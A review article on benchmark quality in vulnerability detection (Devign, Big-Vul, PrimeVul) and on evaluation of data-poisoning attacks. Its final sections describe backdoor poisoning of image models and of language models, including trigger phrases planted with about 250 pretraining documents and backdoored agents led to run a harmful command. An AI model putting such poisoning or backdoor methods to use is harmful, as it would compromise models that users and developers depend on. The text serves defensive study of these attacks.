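A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. Researchers who train models to detect vulnerable code take most of their labels from programmers' fixes. Antivirus verdicts, which supply the labels for most malware datasets, don't help here because programs with vulnerabilities are usually legitimate. Using fixes gives researchers hundreds of thousands of examples from real software, but also many wrong labels and duplicates. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove both with a new benchmark, PrimeVul. One model's F1 score fell from 68 percent on an older dataset to 3 percent on PrimeVul.

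### From a security fix to a label

Programmers record each change to a project as a commit, which shows the code before and after the change. Here is part of an invented commit that fixes a function in the language C. A minus sign marks a line that the programmer removed, and a plus sign marks a new one:

```diff
 int read_name(const unsigned char *msg) {
     char name[64];
     int len = msg[0];
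-    memcpy(name, msg + 1, len);
+    if (len > 64) return -1;
+    memcpy(name, msg + 1, len);
     return save(name, len);
 }
```

The function copies a name from a message into a 64-byte block of memory. The first byte of the message gives the length of the name, which can be up to 255 bytes, so an attacker can send a name longer than 64 bytes and overwrite whatever lies after the block. The fix rejects such messages. A program that collects commits can label the old version "vulnerable" and the new version "benign" without analyzing the code.

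The same commit often changes other functions. Suppose the programmer also edits `handle_message`, which calls `read_name`, to deal with the new error value of -1, and tidies the spacing in `print_help`. Most automatic methods assume that a security fix changes only vulnerable functions, so they label the old versions of all three "vulnerable", although only `read_name` was. Ding and colleagues found both kinds of mislabelled function in existing datasets. They also found vulnerabilities that arise from several functions together, so no single function is clearly at fault.

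Even the label of `read_name` may depend on code outside the function. If `handle_message` already rejected names longer than 64 bytes, no attacker could cause the overflow. Ding and colleagues warn that whether a function is vulnerable may be "an impossible question" without the surrounding code, much as it was for the snippets that VulDeePecker cut to 50 tokens.

### Devign and CodeXGLUE's fixed split

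For *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) wanted more reliable labels than automatic tools could give. They searched the histories of four large C projects for commits whose messages contained security-related words. Four security researchers then spent about 600 hours deciding which of these commits fixed a vulnerability. But each function inherited the label of the commit that changed it, so the invented commit above would still produce two wrong labels.

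Zhou and colleagues released the data for two of the projects, the emulator QEMU and the video software FFmpeg, without an official split. For their own experiments, they randomly assigned 75 percent of each project's functions to training and 25 percent to validation, and they do not mention a separate test set. They also excluded functions that their analysis tool could not process and the 15 percent with the largest code graphs. This left 22,361 functions from QEMU and FFmpeg, whereas the released data has 27,318. Anyone who tests on all the released functions is therefore probably using a different set from the one used for the original scores.

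Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) supplied the missing split when they included Devign in *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of 14 datasets for machine learning on code. They shuffled the 27,318 functions and put 80 percent in the training set and 10 percent each in the validation and test sets. The loading code on Hugging Face reads all the functions from one file and the members of each set from a separate index file, so every user gets the same split. *CodeT5+* (2023), which introduced a family of code models, used this split. The dataset's documentation is less complete. In TensorFlow's catalog entry, *code x glue cc defect detection*, the version is "0.0.0" and the license is unknown.

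CodeXGLUE's split is fixed, but it doesn't group functions by commit or separate them by date. Functions that one commit changed in the same way can appear in both the training and test sets, and a model can train on newer code than it is tested on. The data includes each function's commit identifier, so a team could build a grouped split from the same functions.

A new split would not correct the labels. Ding and colleagues checked 50 of the functions labeled "vulnerable" and judged only 24 percent to be vulnerable. Many of the commits used for labeling did not fix a security problem. Two models tested on CodeXGLUE's split are easy to compare, but the comparison mainly shows which one better predicts labels that are mostly wrong.

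Devign's class balance also makes the task look easier than it is in practice. About 45 percent of the functions from QEMU and FFmpeg are labeled vulnerable. When Zhou and colleagues tested their model on data from all four projects in which only 10 percent of functions were vulnerable, its F1 fell from 73 to 27 percent.

### Big-Vul and CVEfixes

Big-Vul (2020) and CVEfixes (2021) avoid hand labeling. Their creators followed links from CVE records, the public list of known vulnerabilities, to the commits that fixed them. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on vulnerability data, reports that Big-Vul covers 3,754 vulnerabilities in 348 projects and CVEfixes covers 5,365 in 1,754 projects. The CVEfixes paper acknowledges that a fix can change functions that are not vulnerable, but the dataset's labels still depend on the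 assumption that every changed function was vulnerable.

Because these datasets start from CVE records, they also leave out the many vulnerabilities that programmers fix without registering. In a study cited by Nong and colleagues, security-patch detectors trained on publicly listed patches lost up to 90 percent of their F1 score on other security patches.

Ding and colleagues measured label errors and duplicates in several datasets. For the labels, three of them examined 50 functions from a dataset, along with the commit message and the public description of the vulnerability, and decided by majority vote. They took the figures for Big-Vul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, another automatically labeled dataset, from an earlier study with a similar method. For duplicates, they removed spaces and line breaks and then looked for vulnerable test functions that also appeared in the training part:

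| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that were correct | Vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Devign, with CodeXGLUE's split | 24% | 0.6% |
| Big-Vul | 25% | 12.7% |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 3.3% |
| PrimeVul | 86% or 92%, depending on the labeling rule | 0% |

DiverseVul had already removed copies by comparing checksums, but it did not ignore spacing, so a function with one extra space counted as new. In Big-Vul, some functions appear twice with opposite labels, once from before a commit and once from after it, so a model cannot get both right.

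The share of copies depends on the split as well as the data. Ding and colleagues used a split of Big-Vul that another researcher had uploaded. They drew their own random splits of CVEfixes and DiverseVul, and a different draw would have given slightly different percentages.

### How Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul

PrimeVul reuses the commits of older datasets but applies stricter rules:

1. Ding and colleagues merged Big-Vul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and a similar dataset called CrossVul. They left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security.
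2. They removed spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function, computed a checksum and kept one function per checksum. If a function had the same checksum before and after a commit, only its formatting had changed, and they discarded it.
3. They labeled a function "vulnerable" if it was the only one that the fix changed. They also accepted a function if its description in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) named it, or named its file and the fix changed nothing else in that file. They dropped commits in which no function met these rules.
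4. They labeled the repaired versions of these functions "benign", along with functions that the same commits left unchanged.
5. They sorted everything by commit date and put the oldest 80 percent in the training part, the next 10 percent in the validation part and the newest 10 percent in the test part. Functions from the same commit always stayed together.

The commit in the invented example changes three functions, so the rule for commits that change only one function does not apply. If the NVD description mentions `read_name`, PrimeVul labels only that function "vulnerable". If the description mentions neither a function nor a file, PrimeVul leaves out the whole commit.

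PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions from 755 projects. Its fixed split is by date and keeps functions from the same commit together. The test set contains 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions, so 2.7 percent are vulnerable. This is much closer to real software than Devign's 45 percent, although the true share varies between projects and nobody knows it exactly.

Ding and colleagues also introduced a new measure, the Vulnerability Detection Score, which is the share of vulnerable functions that a model misses when its false positive rate is at most 0.5 percent. On PrimeVul's test set, that limit allows 126 false alarms. A model's F1 can improve while this score worsens. When they trained the model UniXcoder to separate vulnerable from benign functions more sharply, its F1 rose from 21.4 to 24.5 percent, but its Vulnerability Detection Score worsened from 89.2 to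 90.5 percent.

Finally, they matched 5,480 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, using only pairs that share at least 80 percent of their text. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and doesn't flag the repaired one. A model that flagged `read_name` just because it calls `memcpy` would get the pair wrong, since both versions call it.

### Why F1 fell from 68 to 3 percent

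The model with the widely quoted drop is StarCoder2, a language model for code with seven billion parameters. Ding and colleagues trained it on each dataset and got these results, all in percent:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | F1 | Vulnerabilities missed at a false positive rate of at most 0.5% | Pairs with both functions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 96.20 | 68.26 | 69.14 | 35.23 |
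| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 97.09 | 3.09 | 96.83 | 0.89 |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.02 | 18.05 | 89.64 | 2.30 |

The collapse does not show up in accuracy, which is higher on PrimeVul. A detector that labeled every function there as not vulnerable would be 97.3 percent accurate. The accuracy and F1 in the second row imply that StarCoder2 found about 12 of the 695 vulnerable functions and raised about 71 false alarms.

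The 3 percent F1 score comes from a model trained on Big-Vul. Training on PrimeVul's training set instead raised F1 to 18 percent, so about 15 points of the fall came from training and testing on different benchmarks. The fairest comparison is therefore 68 percent on Big-Vul against 18 percent on PrimeVul.

Exact copies explain little of that gap. StarCoder2 flagged the vulnerable function in about 77 percent of Big-Vul's pairs. If it had the same recall on the whole test set and found all of the 12.7 percent of functions with a copy in the training set, its recall on the others would still be about 74 percent.

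The smaller share of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul explains somewhat more. StarCoder2's recall of 77 percent and its other scores on Big-Vul imply that about 5 percent of Big-Vul's test functions are labeled vulnerable and that the model's false positive rate was just under 3 percent. The same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of about 56 percent at PrimeVul's class balance.

The remaining fall, from about 56 to 18 percent, has several possible causes. PrimeVul's test functions are newer than its training functions, and no commit appears in both parts. Its mix of projects also differs from Big-Vul's, as does the meaning of its labels, because a model can score well on Big-Vul by recognizing functions that a security fix happened to touch. After training on Big-Vul, StarCoder2 flagged 6 or 7 percent of Big-Vul's test functions but only 0.3 percent of PrimeVul's, which suggests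 that it had learned clues specific to Big-Vul. Ding and colleagues did not test these changes separately. A random split of PrimeVul with the same labels would show how much the split by date contributes.

The pairs are harder still. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, classified both functions correctly in 12.9 percent of the 564 test pairs, compared with 22.7 percent for random guessing. Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not beat random guessing. That comparison understates its ability, because GPT-4 usually gave the same answer for both functions, which is always wrong on this test, while a random guesser gives different answers half the time. When GPT-4 did give different answers, they were correct in about 73 pairs and reversed in about 47. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so the model had some ability to tell a vulnerable function from its repair,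 though far too little to be useful. All seven models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current ones.

### Remaining problems with PrimeVul

PrimeVul's labels are much better than those of its sources, but the evidence for their accuracy is limited. Each accuracy figure appears to come from a sample of 50 functions. With so few, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 74 to 93 percent for functions that were the only ones changed, and about 81 to 97 percent for those that the NVD check identified. The people who checked the labels had also designed the labeling rules. If 8 to 14 percent of the labels are wrong, about 56 to 97 of the 695 "vulnerable" test functions are not vulnerable.

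The check did not cover benign functions either. Some may contain vulnerabilities nobody has found yet, and some repairs may be incomplete, so a detector that correctly flagged these functions would be marked wrong. If 1 percent of the benign test functions were vulnerable, that would be 252 functions, more than a third of the number labeled "vulnerable".

The stricter rules also favor simple cases. A fix that changes five functions enters PrimeVul only if the NVD description identifies one of them, so vulnerabilities that involve several functions are probably underrepresented. Better rules also cannot make every label reliable. Mono, a study described by Nong and colleagues, re-examined another benchmark labeled from patches. It corrected 31 percent of the labels, and for a further 16.7 percent of the vulnerabilities it could not reliably determine the cause from the code supplied.

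Nong and colleagues note that a split by date guards against contamination only when the test items are newer than the model's training data. The commits in PrimeVul were public before its release, so a language model may have seen both the vulnerable code and its repair before fine-tuning. Contamination cannot explain the low scores from 2024, because it would raise them. It matters more for a newer model that scores well, since its training data are more likely to include the benchmark itself.

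PrimeVul also exists in two versions. In September 2024 its maintainers released v0.1, which adds descriptions of the vulnerabilities, links to the original commits and a copy of each function's whole file. According to the project's page, DLVulDet's *PrimeVul* (2024), v0.1 contains only the vulnerabilities for which they could find this information, while the original release has the full set from the paper. They kept both available so others can repeat the original tests, but "tested on PrimeVul" no longer identifies which version was used. The project's instructions specify an exact version of one software library for the model CodeGen2.5 but tell users of StarCoder2 to install the newest version, which changes over time.

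### Later work with PrimeVul

Researchers soon adopted PrimeVul. DLVulDet lists PrimeVul's use in an evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.5 in June 2024. Researchers also began to discuss the low scores, which *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) names as the major issue with results on PrimeVul and DiverseVul.

*Learning to Focus* (2025) trains a model to pick out the parts of a function that matter for detecting a vulnerability. It derives extra labels from the training set and leaves the validation and test sets unchanged. Its tool cannot parse 9.84 percent of the functions, but the paper keeps those functions whole, which lets others compare results on the same items. Zhou and colleagues had removed such functions from Devign, which changes the test and probably makes it easier.

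Other teams have built datasets on PrimeVul. Nong and colleagues mention two that add written explanations of why a function is vulnerable. If a PrimeVul label is wrong, these datasets can contain a plausible but false explanation for it, and any later correction to PrimeVul would have to be made in them too.

### How many datasets address leakage

Nong and colleagues give the broadest recent picture of vulnerability data. From 1,522 papers they selected 111 for close reading, of which 93 introduced a dataset. A language model drafted the coding, and the authors checked every entry against the papers. Leakage between training and test data was a possible concern for 90 of the datasets:

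| How the creators dealt with leakage | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Not addressed | 49 |
| Removed duplicates | 15 |
| Split by date | 13 |
| Used data that models are unlikely to have seen in training | 5 |
| Split at random without removing duplicates | 5 |
| Kept each project in one part | 3 |

The review does not count fixed splits directly. But its table would list a dataset with an ordinary random split as "split at random", so the 49 datasets in the top row apparently had no described split. If so, at most 41 of the 90 datasets had a fixed split from the start. The real number is probably lower, because a paper can describe a split without publishing the list of items. Devign, for example, described a split but had no published list until Lu and colleagues supplied one.

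Only 62 of the 93 datasets were public. Five were unavailable, one was available on request, and the papers for the other 25 did not mention availability. These figures are approximate. For example, Nong and colleagues list Devign among the papers that did not mention availability, although Zhou and colleagues, who created Devign, announced the release of two of its four project datasets.

Nong and colleagues count the labels of both Devign and PrimeVul as "verified", which means that someone checked them independently. Verified labels can still be wrong, as three out of four of Devign's were in Ding and colleagues' sample. A program assigned PrimeVul's labels, and people checked only samples of them. Nong and colleagues also deliberately chose influential and unusual papers, so their percentages may not hold for the whole field.

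*Direction for Detection*, by Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, examined 87 frequently cited papers that propose vulnerability detection methods and were available by September 2024. On the three most popular datasets, they found no significant upward trend in F1 over the years, even though the papers regularly claimed progress. They caution that the scores are hard to compare because the papers split the data and removed duplicates in different ways. The methods may have improved without F1 rising, or stayed the same while the tests changed.

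JavaVulBench (2026) contains 30,637 Java methods, split in five ways, including at random, by date, by project and by type of vulnerability. A team could run the same model on each split to see how much its score depends on familiar projects or older code. Nong and colleagues found no other dataset that offered several splits and also checked each model for contamination.

### Isolated functions and whole projects

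Researchers can easily collect large numbers of isolated functions because a program can extract them from commits without building or running the software. They can also generate examples with tools such as VinJ, which Nong and colleagues describe. VinJ inserts vulnerabilities into existing code and produced 686,000 examples at 0.4 seconds each, but only 69 percent of its output was actually vulnerable. In another study they cite, models that insert vulnerabilities were 79.4 percent accurate on synthetic code and 10 percent on real code.

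A whole project contains the calling functions and settings that determine whether an attack can succeed, but preparing one takes far more work. Of the 41 datasets of code examples that Nong and colleagues reviewed, 20 used vulnerabilities from real software, only three kept the code in its deployed form, and two did both. Tests that require a working attack to prove the vulnerability, which researchers now use for AI agents, are even scarcer. Of the 448 known vulnerabilities initially considered for one such benchmark, only 23 were usable.

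Chance has a large effect on scores when a benchmark has few items. If a system solves half of 23 tasks, the standard deviation of its score is about 10 percentage points. For a detector that finds half of PrimeVul's 695 vulnerable test functions, it is about 2 points, assuming the functions are independent.

In *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) match each kind of test to the claim it can support. Frozen data with a fixed split can be used to compare models under that benchmark's conditions. To claim that a system works on real projects, researchers need a specific version of each project, a way to build and run it, and tests of both its security and its normal functions.

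Ristea and colleagues found that 63 percent of the papers in their survey worked with single functions, partly because the popular datasets contain nothing else. With PrimeVul v0.1, a team can give its model the whole file around each function, or follow the link to the commit and retrieve the entire project, and still use the published labels and split. Comparing scores with and without this context would show how many functions a model misclassifies only because it lacks the surrounding code.

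## Data poisoning: attacks compared under one protocol and at larger scale

In data poisoning, an attacker adds to or alters a model's training data so that the model makes certain mistakes. The result of a poisoning test depends on the data, the type of model, how its owner trains it and how much the attacker may change. Researchers used to choose these settings differently for each new attack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reran four attacks under one protocol and found that changing only the type of model could cut an attack's success rate from 92 percent to 4 percent.

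### Poisoned data and backdoors

Poisoning is possible because developers train many models on data that nobody has checked item by item, such as images and text from the public web. Some poisoning attacks create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in a picture or a phrase in a text. For example, a vision system might fail to identify anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol. Other attacks need no trigger and make the model misclassify one particular image. The model works normally on almost everything else, so ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal either kind of attack. Adversarial examples, by contrast, require no access to the training data.

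A poisoning attack is "clean-label" if the altered images keep their correct labels and still look natural, so a person checking the training data would probably accept them.

### Changing one setting at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues chose four attacks that their creators had described as clean-label. Feature collision and convex polytope each target a single image, while the clean-label backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor target any image with a certain patch. All four had been tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes with 50,000 training images, but the tests otherwise differed widely. The settings that Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated used between 5 and 800 poisoned images. One attack had to work on a model trained from scratch, while the others only had to affect a model that had been trained on clean images and then trained further.

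The original papers also reported only 30 trials per experiment for feature collision, 50 for convex polytope and ten on CIFAR-10 for the hidden-trigger backdoor. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials of each attack, randomly drawing a trained model, a target image and the images to alter for each trial. For a success rate of 50 percent, the standard error (the standard deviation of the measured rate) is 5 percentage points with 100 trials and 16 with ten.

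They then changed one part of each original setting. The table shows success rates in percent:

| Setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Ordinary training with data augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the attacked model | 4 | 88 (same as original) | 80 | 18 |
| Smaller changes to images | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
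| Earlier training on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Type of model unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 (same as original) | 2 |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | 40 | not tested | not tested |

Data augmentation, a standard part of training image classifiers, randomly flips and crops the training images so that the model sees a slightly different version each time. With augmentation and SGD, a common training algorithm, feature collision's success rate fell from 92 to 51 percent. For convex polytope, the paper's text reports a fall from 88 to 19.09 percent, but its appendix gives the second figure as 12 percent. The appendix's figure is more likely correct, because a success rate over 100 trials has to be a whole-number percentage and the reported standard error matches 12 percent.

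For the first two attacks, this row reflects both added augmentation and a switch to SGD from Adam, the training algorithm their creators had used. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added augmentation but kept Adam, feature collision succeeded in 42 percent of trials and convex polytope in 37 percent. Switching to SGD therefore made convex polytope much weaker but did not weaken feature collision, although they describe models trained with SGD as harder to poison in general.

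The type of model mattered most for feature collision. The original feature collision experiments used a variant of AlexNet, an early image network that few people would now choose. Of the four attacks, it had the highest success rate in the original settings and the lowest on the more common ResNet-18, where it succeeded in only 4 percent of trials.

A larger change to the images gives the attacker more control but is easier to see. Each color value in an image runs from 0 to 255, and the convex polytope test had allowed changes of up to 25.5. Feature collision had no fixed limit, only a penalty for large changes, and it made one photo of a cat unrecognizable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited every change to 8, the success rate fell to 7 percent for feature collision and 10 percent for the clean-label backdoor, while convex polytope still succeeded in 80 percent of trials.

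More realistic settings weakened some attacks but not others. In the original tests of three attacks, the model's earlier and later training used the same images. When the earlier training used a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, two of the attacks became much weaker, but convex polytope succeeded every time. Researchers who tested only one attack could not have predicted how the change would affect the others.

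### Why "1 percent poisoned" can mislead

Papers usually describe an attacker's budget as the share of the training data that the attacker may alter. But 1 percent of 500 images is five images, and 1 percent of 50,000 is 500. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1 percent and varied the size of the dataset:

| Poisoned images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
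|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 500 of 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Which of two poisoning attacks is stronger can depend on the size of the dataset, even when both poison the same percentage of it. With 1 percent of the data poisoned, convex polytope succeeds 100 percent of the time on 500 images, compared with 6 percent for the clean-label backdoor. On 50,000 images, convex polytope succeeds 26 percent of the time and the clean-label backdoor 92 percent. If one paper tested convex polytope only on the smaller set and another tested the clean-label backdoor only on the larger one, they would report rates of 100 and 92 percent, and the attacks would appear about equally strong.

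The number of poisoned images is not a sufficient measure either. In separate tests, feature collision with 250 poisoned images succeeded in 93 percent of trials when the dataset had 2,500 images, but in only 14 percent when it had 25,000. The altered images all come from one class, and each class in the smaller dataset had 250 images, so the attacker had altered every image in that class. A paper should therefore report the number of poisoned items, the size of the dataset and, for attacks that alter items from a single class, the size of that class.

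### The released benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues published a benchmark that fixes most of these choices. It uses CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A published random seed, a starting number that makes random choices repeatable, determines the target images and the images the attacker may alter, so every attack is tested on the same cases. No color value may change by more than 8, and backdoor patches must measure 5 by 5 pixels. The benchmark fixes the patch size because the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate rose from 20 percent with a 3-by-3 patch to 69 percent with an 8-by-8 one.

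The benchmark has three kinds of test. In two, a model pretrained on clean data learns a new task from data that include poisoned images. In one of these, the attacker knows the exact model, and in the other, the attacker has to prepare the images on a different one. In the third kind of test, a model is trained from scratch on the poisoned dataset. For CIFAR-10, the attacker may alter 25 of 2,500 images in the first two tests and 500 of 50,000 in the third.

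To judge whether the benchmark's limit of 25 poisoned images was realistic, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. The limit is 10 percent of one class, so it is generous for an attacker who controls one website.

They added two newer attacks, bullseye polytope and Witches' Brew, and reported these success rates in percent:

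| Attack | CIFAR-10, known model | CIFAR-10, unknown model | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known model | TinyImageNet, unknown model | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
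| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The four original attacks almost never worked on models trained from scratch. Some of the lowest success rates in the table may not reflect poisoning. The ResNet-18 models in the CIFAR-10 transfer test were about 80 percent accurate without any poison. If their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would put about 2 percent of images in the class the attacker wanted. Publishing results from the same trials with clean training data would show how many successes were ordinary mistakes.

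The attacks also rank differently on the two datasets. Convex polytope beats feature collision on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows the model, but loses to it on TinyImageNet. Against models trained from scratch, bullseye polytope succeeded in 2.3 percent of trials on CIFAR-10 and 44 percent on TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet figure comes from only 25 trials, because Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted researchers with modest computers to be able to run the benchmark. With so few trials, its standard error is about 10 points, which is still much smaller than the gap between the datasets.

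### Witches' Brew and the cost of ImageNet

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tested their attack on the same CIFAR-10 cases and got an average success rate of 29.7 percent, compared with the 26 percent that Schwarzschild and colleagues reported. With 100 cases on each of three types of model, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The two groups therefore got similar results for the same attack, and the mixed settings in earlier papers had made such agreement hard to check.

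Geiping and colleagues also reported 40.7 percent for a stronger version, but they prepared its poisoned images on all three types of model in the test, while the benchmark allows the attacker only one. The higher figure is for a better-informed attacker, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

Their experiments also help explain why attack success fell under data augmentation in the earlier results. In one test, augmentation cut their attack's success from 100 to 32.5 percent. When they allowed for augmentation while preparing the images, success rose to 91 percent. An attack may therefore fail under ordinary training only because its designers never tested it under those conditions.

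A poisoned dataset does not work every time, because a model's random starting point and the order of its training images also affect the outcome. For each CIFAR-10 experiment, Geiping and colleagues prepared ten poisoned datasets and trained eight models on each, 80 in all. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, they trained one model per dataset. They reported that poisoning 0.05 percent of ImageNet succeeded 80 percent of the time. That would be eight of ten cases, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 49 to 94 percent.

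Training only one model per poisoned dataset also hides how reliably the poison works. In a test on Google's AutoML service, Geiping and colleagues trained five models on one poisoned version of ImageNet, and the attack succeeded fully in one of them. If they had trained only one model, they would most likely have counted this dataset as a failure.

Preparing the poisoned images took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500-plus days for an earlier method, MetaPoison. This made attacks on ImageNet practical to study. The main remaining obstacle was that each further trial still required training an ImageNet model from scratch.

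Geiping and colleagues published their random seeds and the identity of each target image. On CIFAR-10, they used one group of seeds to tune the attack and another to evaluate it. They encouraged later researchers to draw new targets, because attacks could become specialized to the published ones. A benchmark with fixed targets has the same weakness, so new attacks should be tested on both the fixed targets and some new ones.

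### Small datasets and poorly trained models

Security researchers have relied heavily on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, partly because larger models cost so much to train. In *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) addressed this by collecting 910 image classifiers that other people had already trained and published. Of these, 245 came from research on the security and privacy of machine learning, mostly on adversarial examples. Most of the 245 had been trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, a set of small photos of house numbers. Only a few papers used larger datasets such as ImageNet.

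Many of the security researchers' models were also less accurate than they could have been. On CIFAR-100, the models in well-known papers on two other attacks averaged 69.0 percent accuracy, compared with 78.5 percent for the public models that Zhang and colleagues collected from outside security research. Such a gap can reverse a conclusion, as it did for model stealing, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model from its outputs. More accurate models were harder to copy among the ordinary public CIFAR-10 models, but easier to copy among the security researchers' poorly trained ones.

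Zhang and colleagues then ran three backdoor detectors on public models that were very unlikely to contain backdoors. Neural Cleanse, which searches a model for possible triggers, flagged 20.9 percent of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7 percent of the SVHN models, far higher rates than in its original paper. Zhang and colleagues judged these alarms false because the suspected triggers covered large parts of the image, and one showed the outline of a bird, the class it was supposed to imitate. STRIP and NEO, which examine inputs instead, raised no false alarms. The test included no models with backdoors, so it does not show how many backdoors STRIP and NEO would find.

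Even this study had to run its detector tests on small datasets. Neural Cleanse took 802 seconds to check one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues estimated that checking a model trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, would take at least 100 times as long, or about 22 hours.

### 250 documents in language models

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, so attacking a larger model would require more documents. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters,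 the adjustable numbers in a model. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got more text.

They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 resulting combinations, 72 in all. They then compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the phrase. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

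With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and the increase in perplexity was above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens:

- For the 600-million-parameter model, that was 420,000 of 12 billion tokens, or 0.0035 percent.
- For the 13-billion-parameter model, it was 420,000 of 260 billion, or 0.00016 percent.

If success had required a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents instead of 250. But "near-constant" is a rough description. The experiment tested only three document counts, so the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 and could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5. With 250 documents, the smallest model was also the last to learn the backdoor. According to Anthropic, its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the larger models.

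Souly and colleagues withheld their code and data because releasing them might help attackers. Other teams can follow the published description but cannot test a defense on the same poisoned documents.

### What smaller experiments predicted and missed

Experiments that used less compute led to the same conclusion as the 72 pretraining runs. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, a half-trained public model, with between 0.1 and 5 percent of the data poisoned, and found that success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a finished model, with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. The image experiments of 2021 had also shown that the poisoned share was a poor measure, but they did not suggest that a constant number of poisoned examples would be enough.

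A test right after pretraining cannot show whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, then gave the models clean training as agents that carry out computer tasks. The backdoor survived and made the agents run a harmful command. The study counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the success rate was 13 percent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52 percent for 1.7 billion and 93 percent for 4 billion. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the increase came from model size.

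For this more complex behavior, 250 documents would probably not have been enough. With the less effective trigger, 2,500 documents gave a success rate of only 1.4 percent in the largest model. This figure comes from a single training run, and results vary widely between runs. At the 0.1 percent poisoning rate, the run used for this comparison had a success rate of 20 percent, while the average of three runs was 10.5 percent.

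Larger models sometimes retain less of the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks meant to make models favor one named person or thing over another. The effect after pretraining was about the same for models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After training to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the largest less than 15 percent. This study and the one on triggered commands examined different behaviors, with different training and measures, so neither trend is a safe basis for predicting the other behavior in a much larger model.

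The poisoned share is still useful for measuring damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that perplexity on clean text rises approximately as a power of the poisoned share:

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* are numbers estimated from experiments. Doubling the poisoned share doubles Δ if *a* is 1 and quadruples it if *a* is 2. Halder and colleagues found that *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so a curve fitted to a small model could be a poor predictor for a large one.

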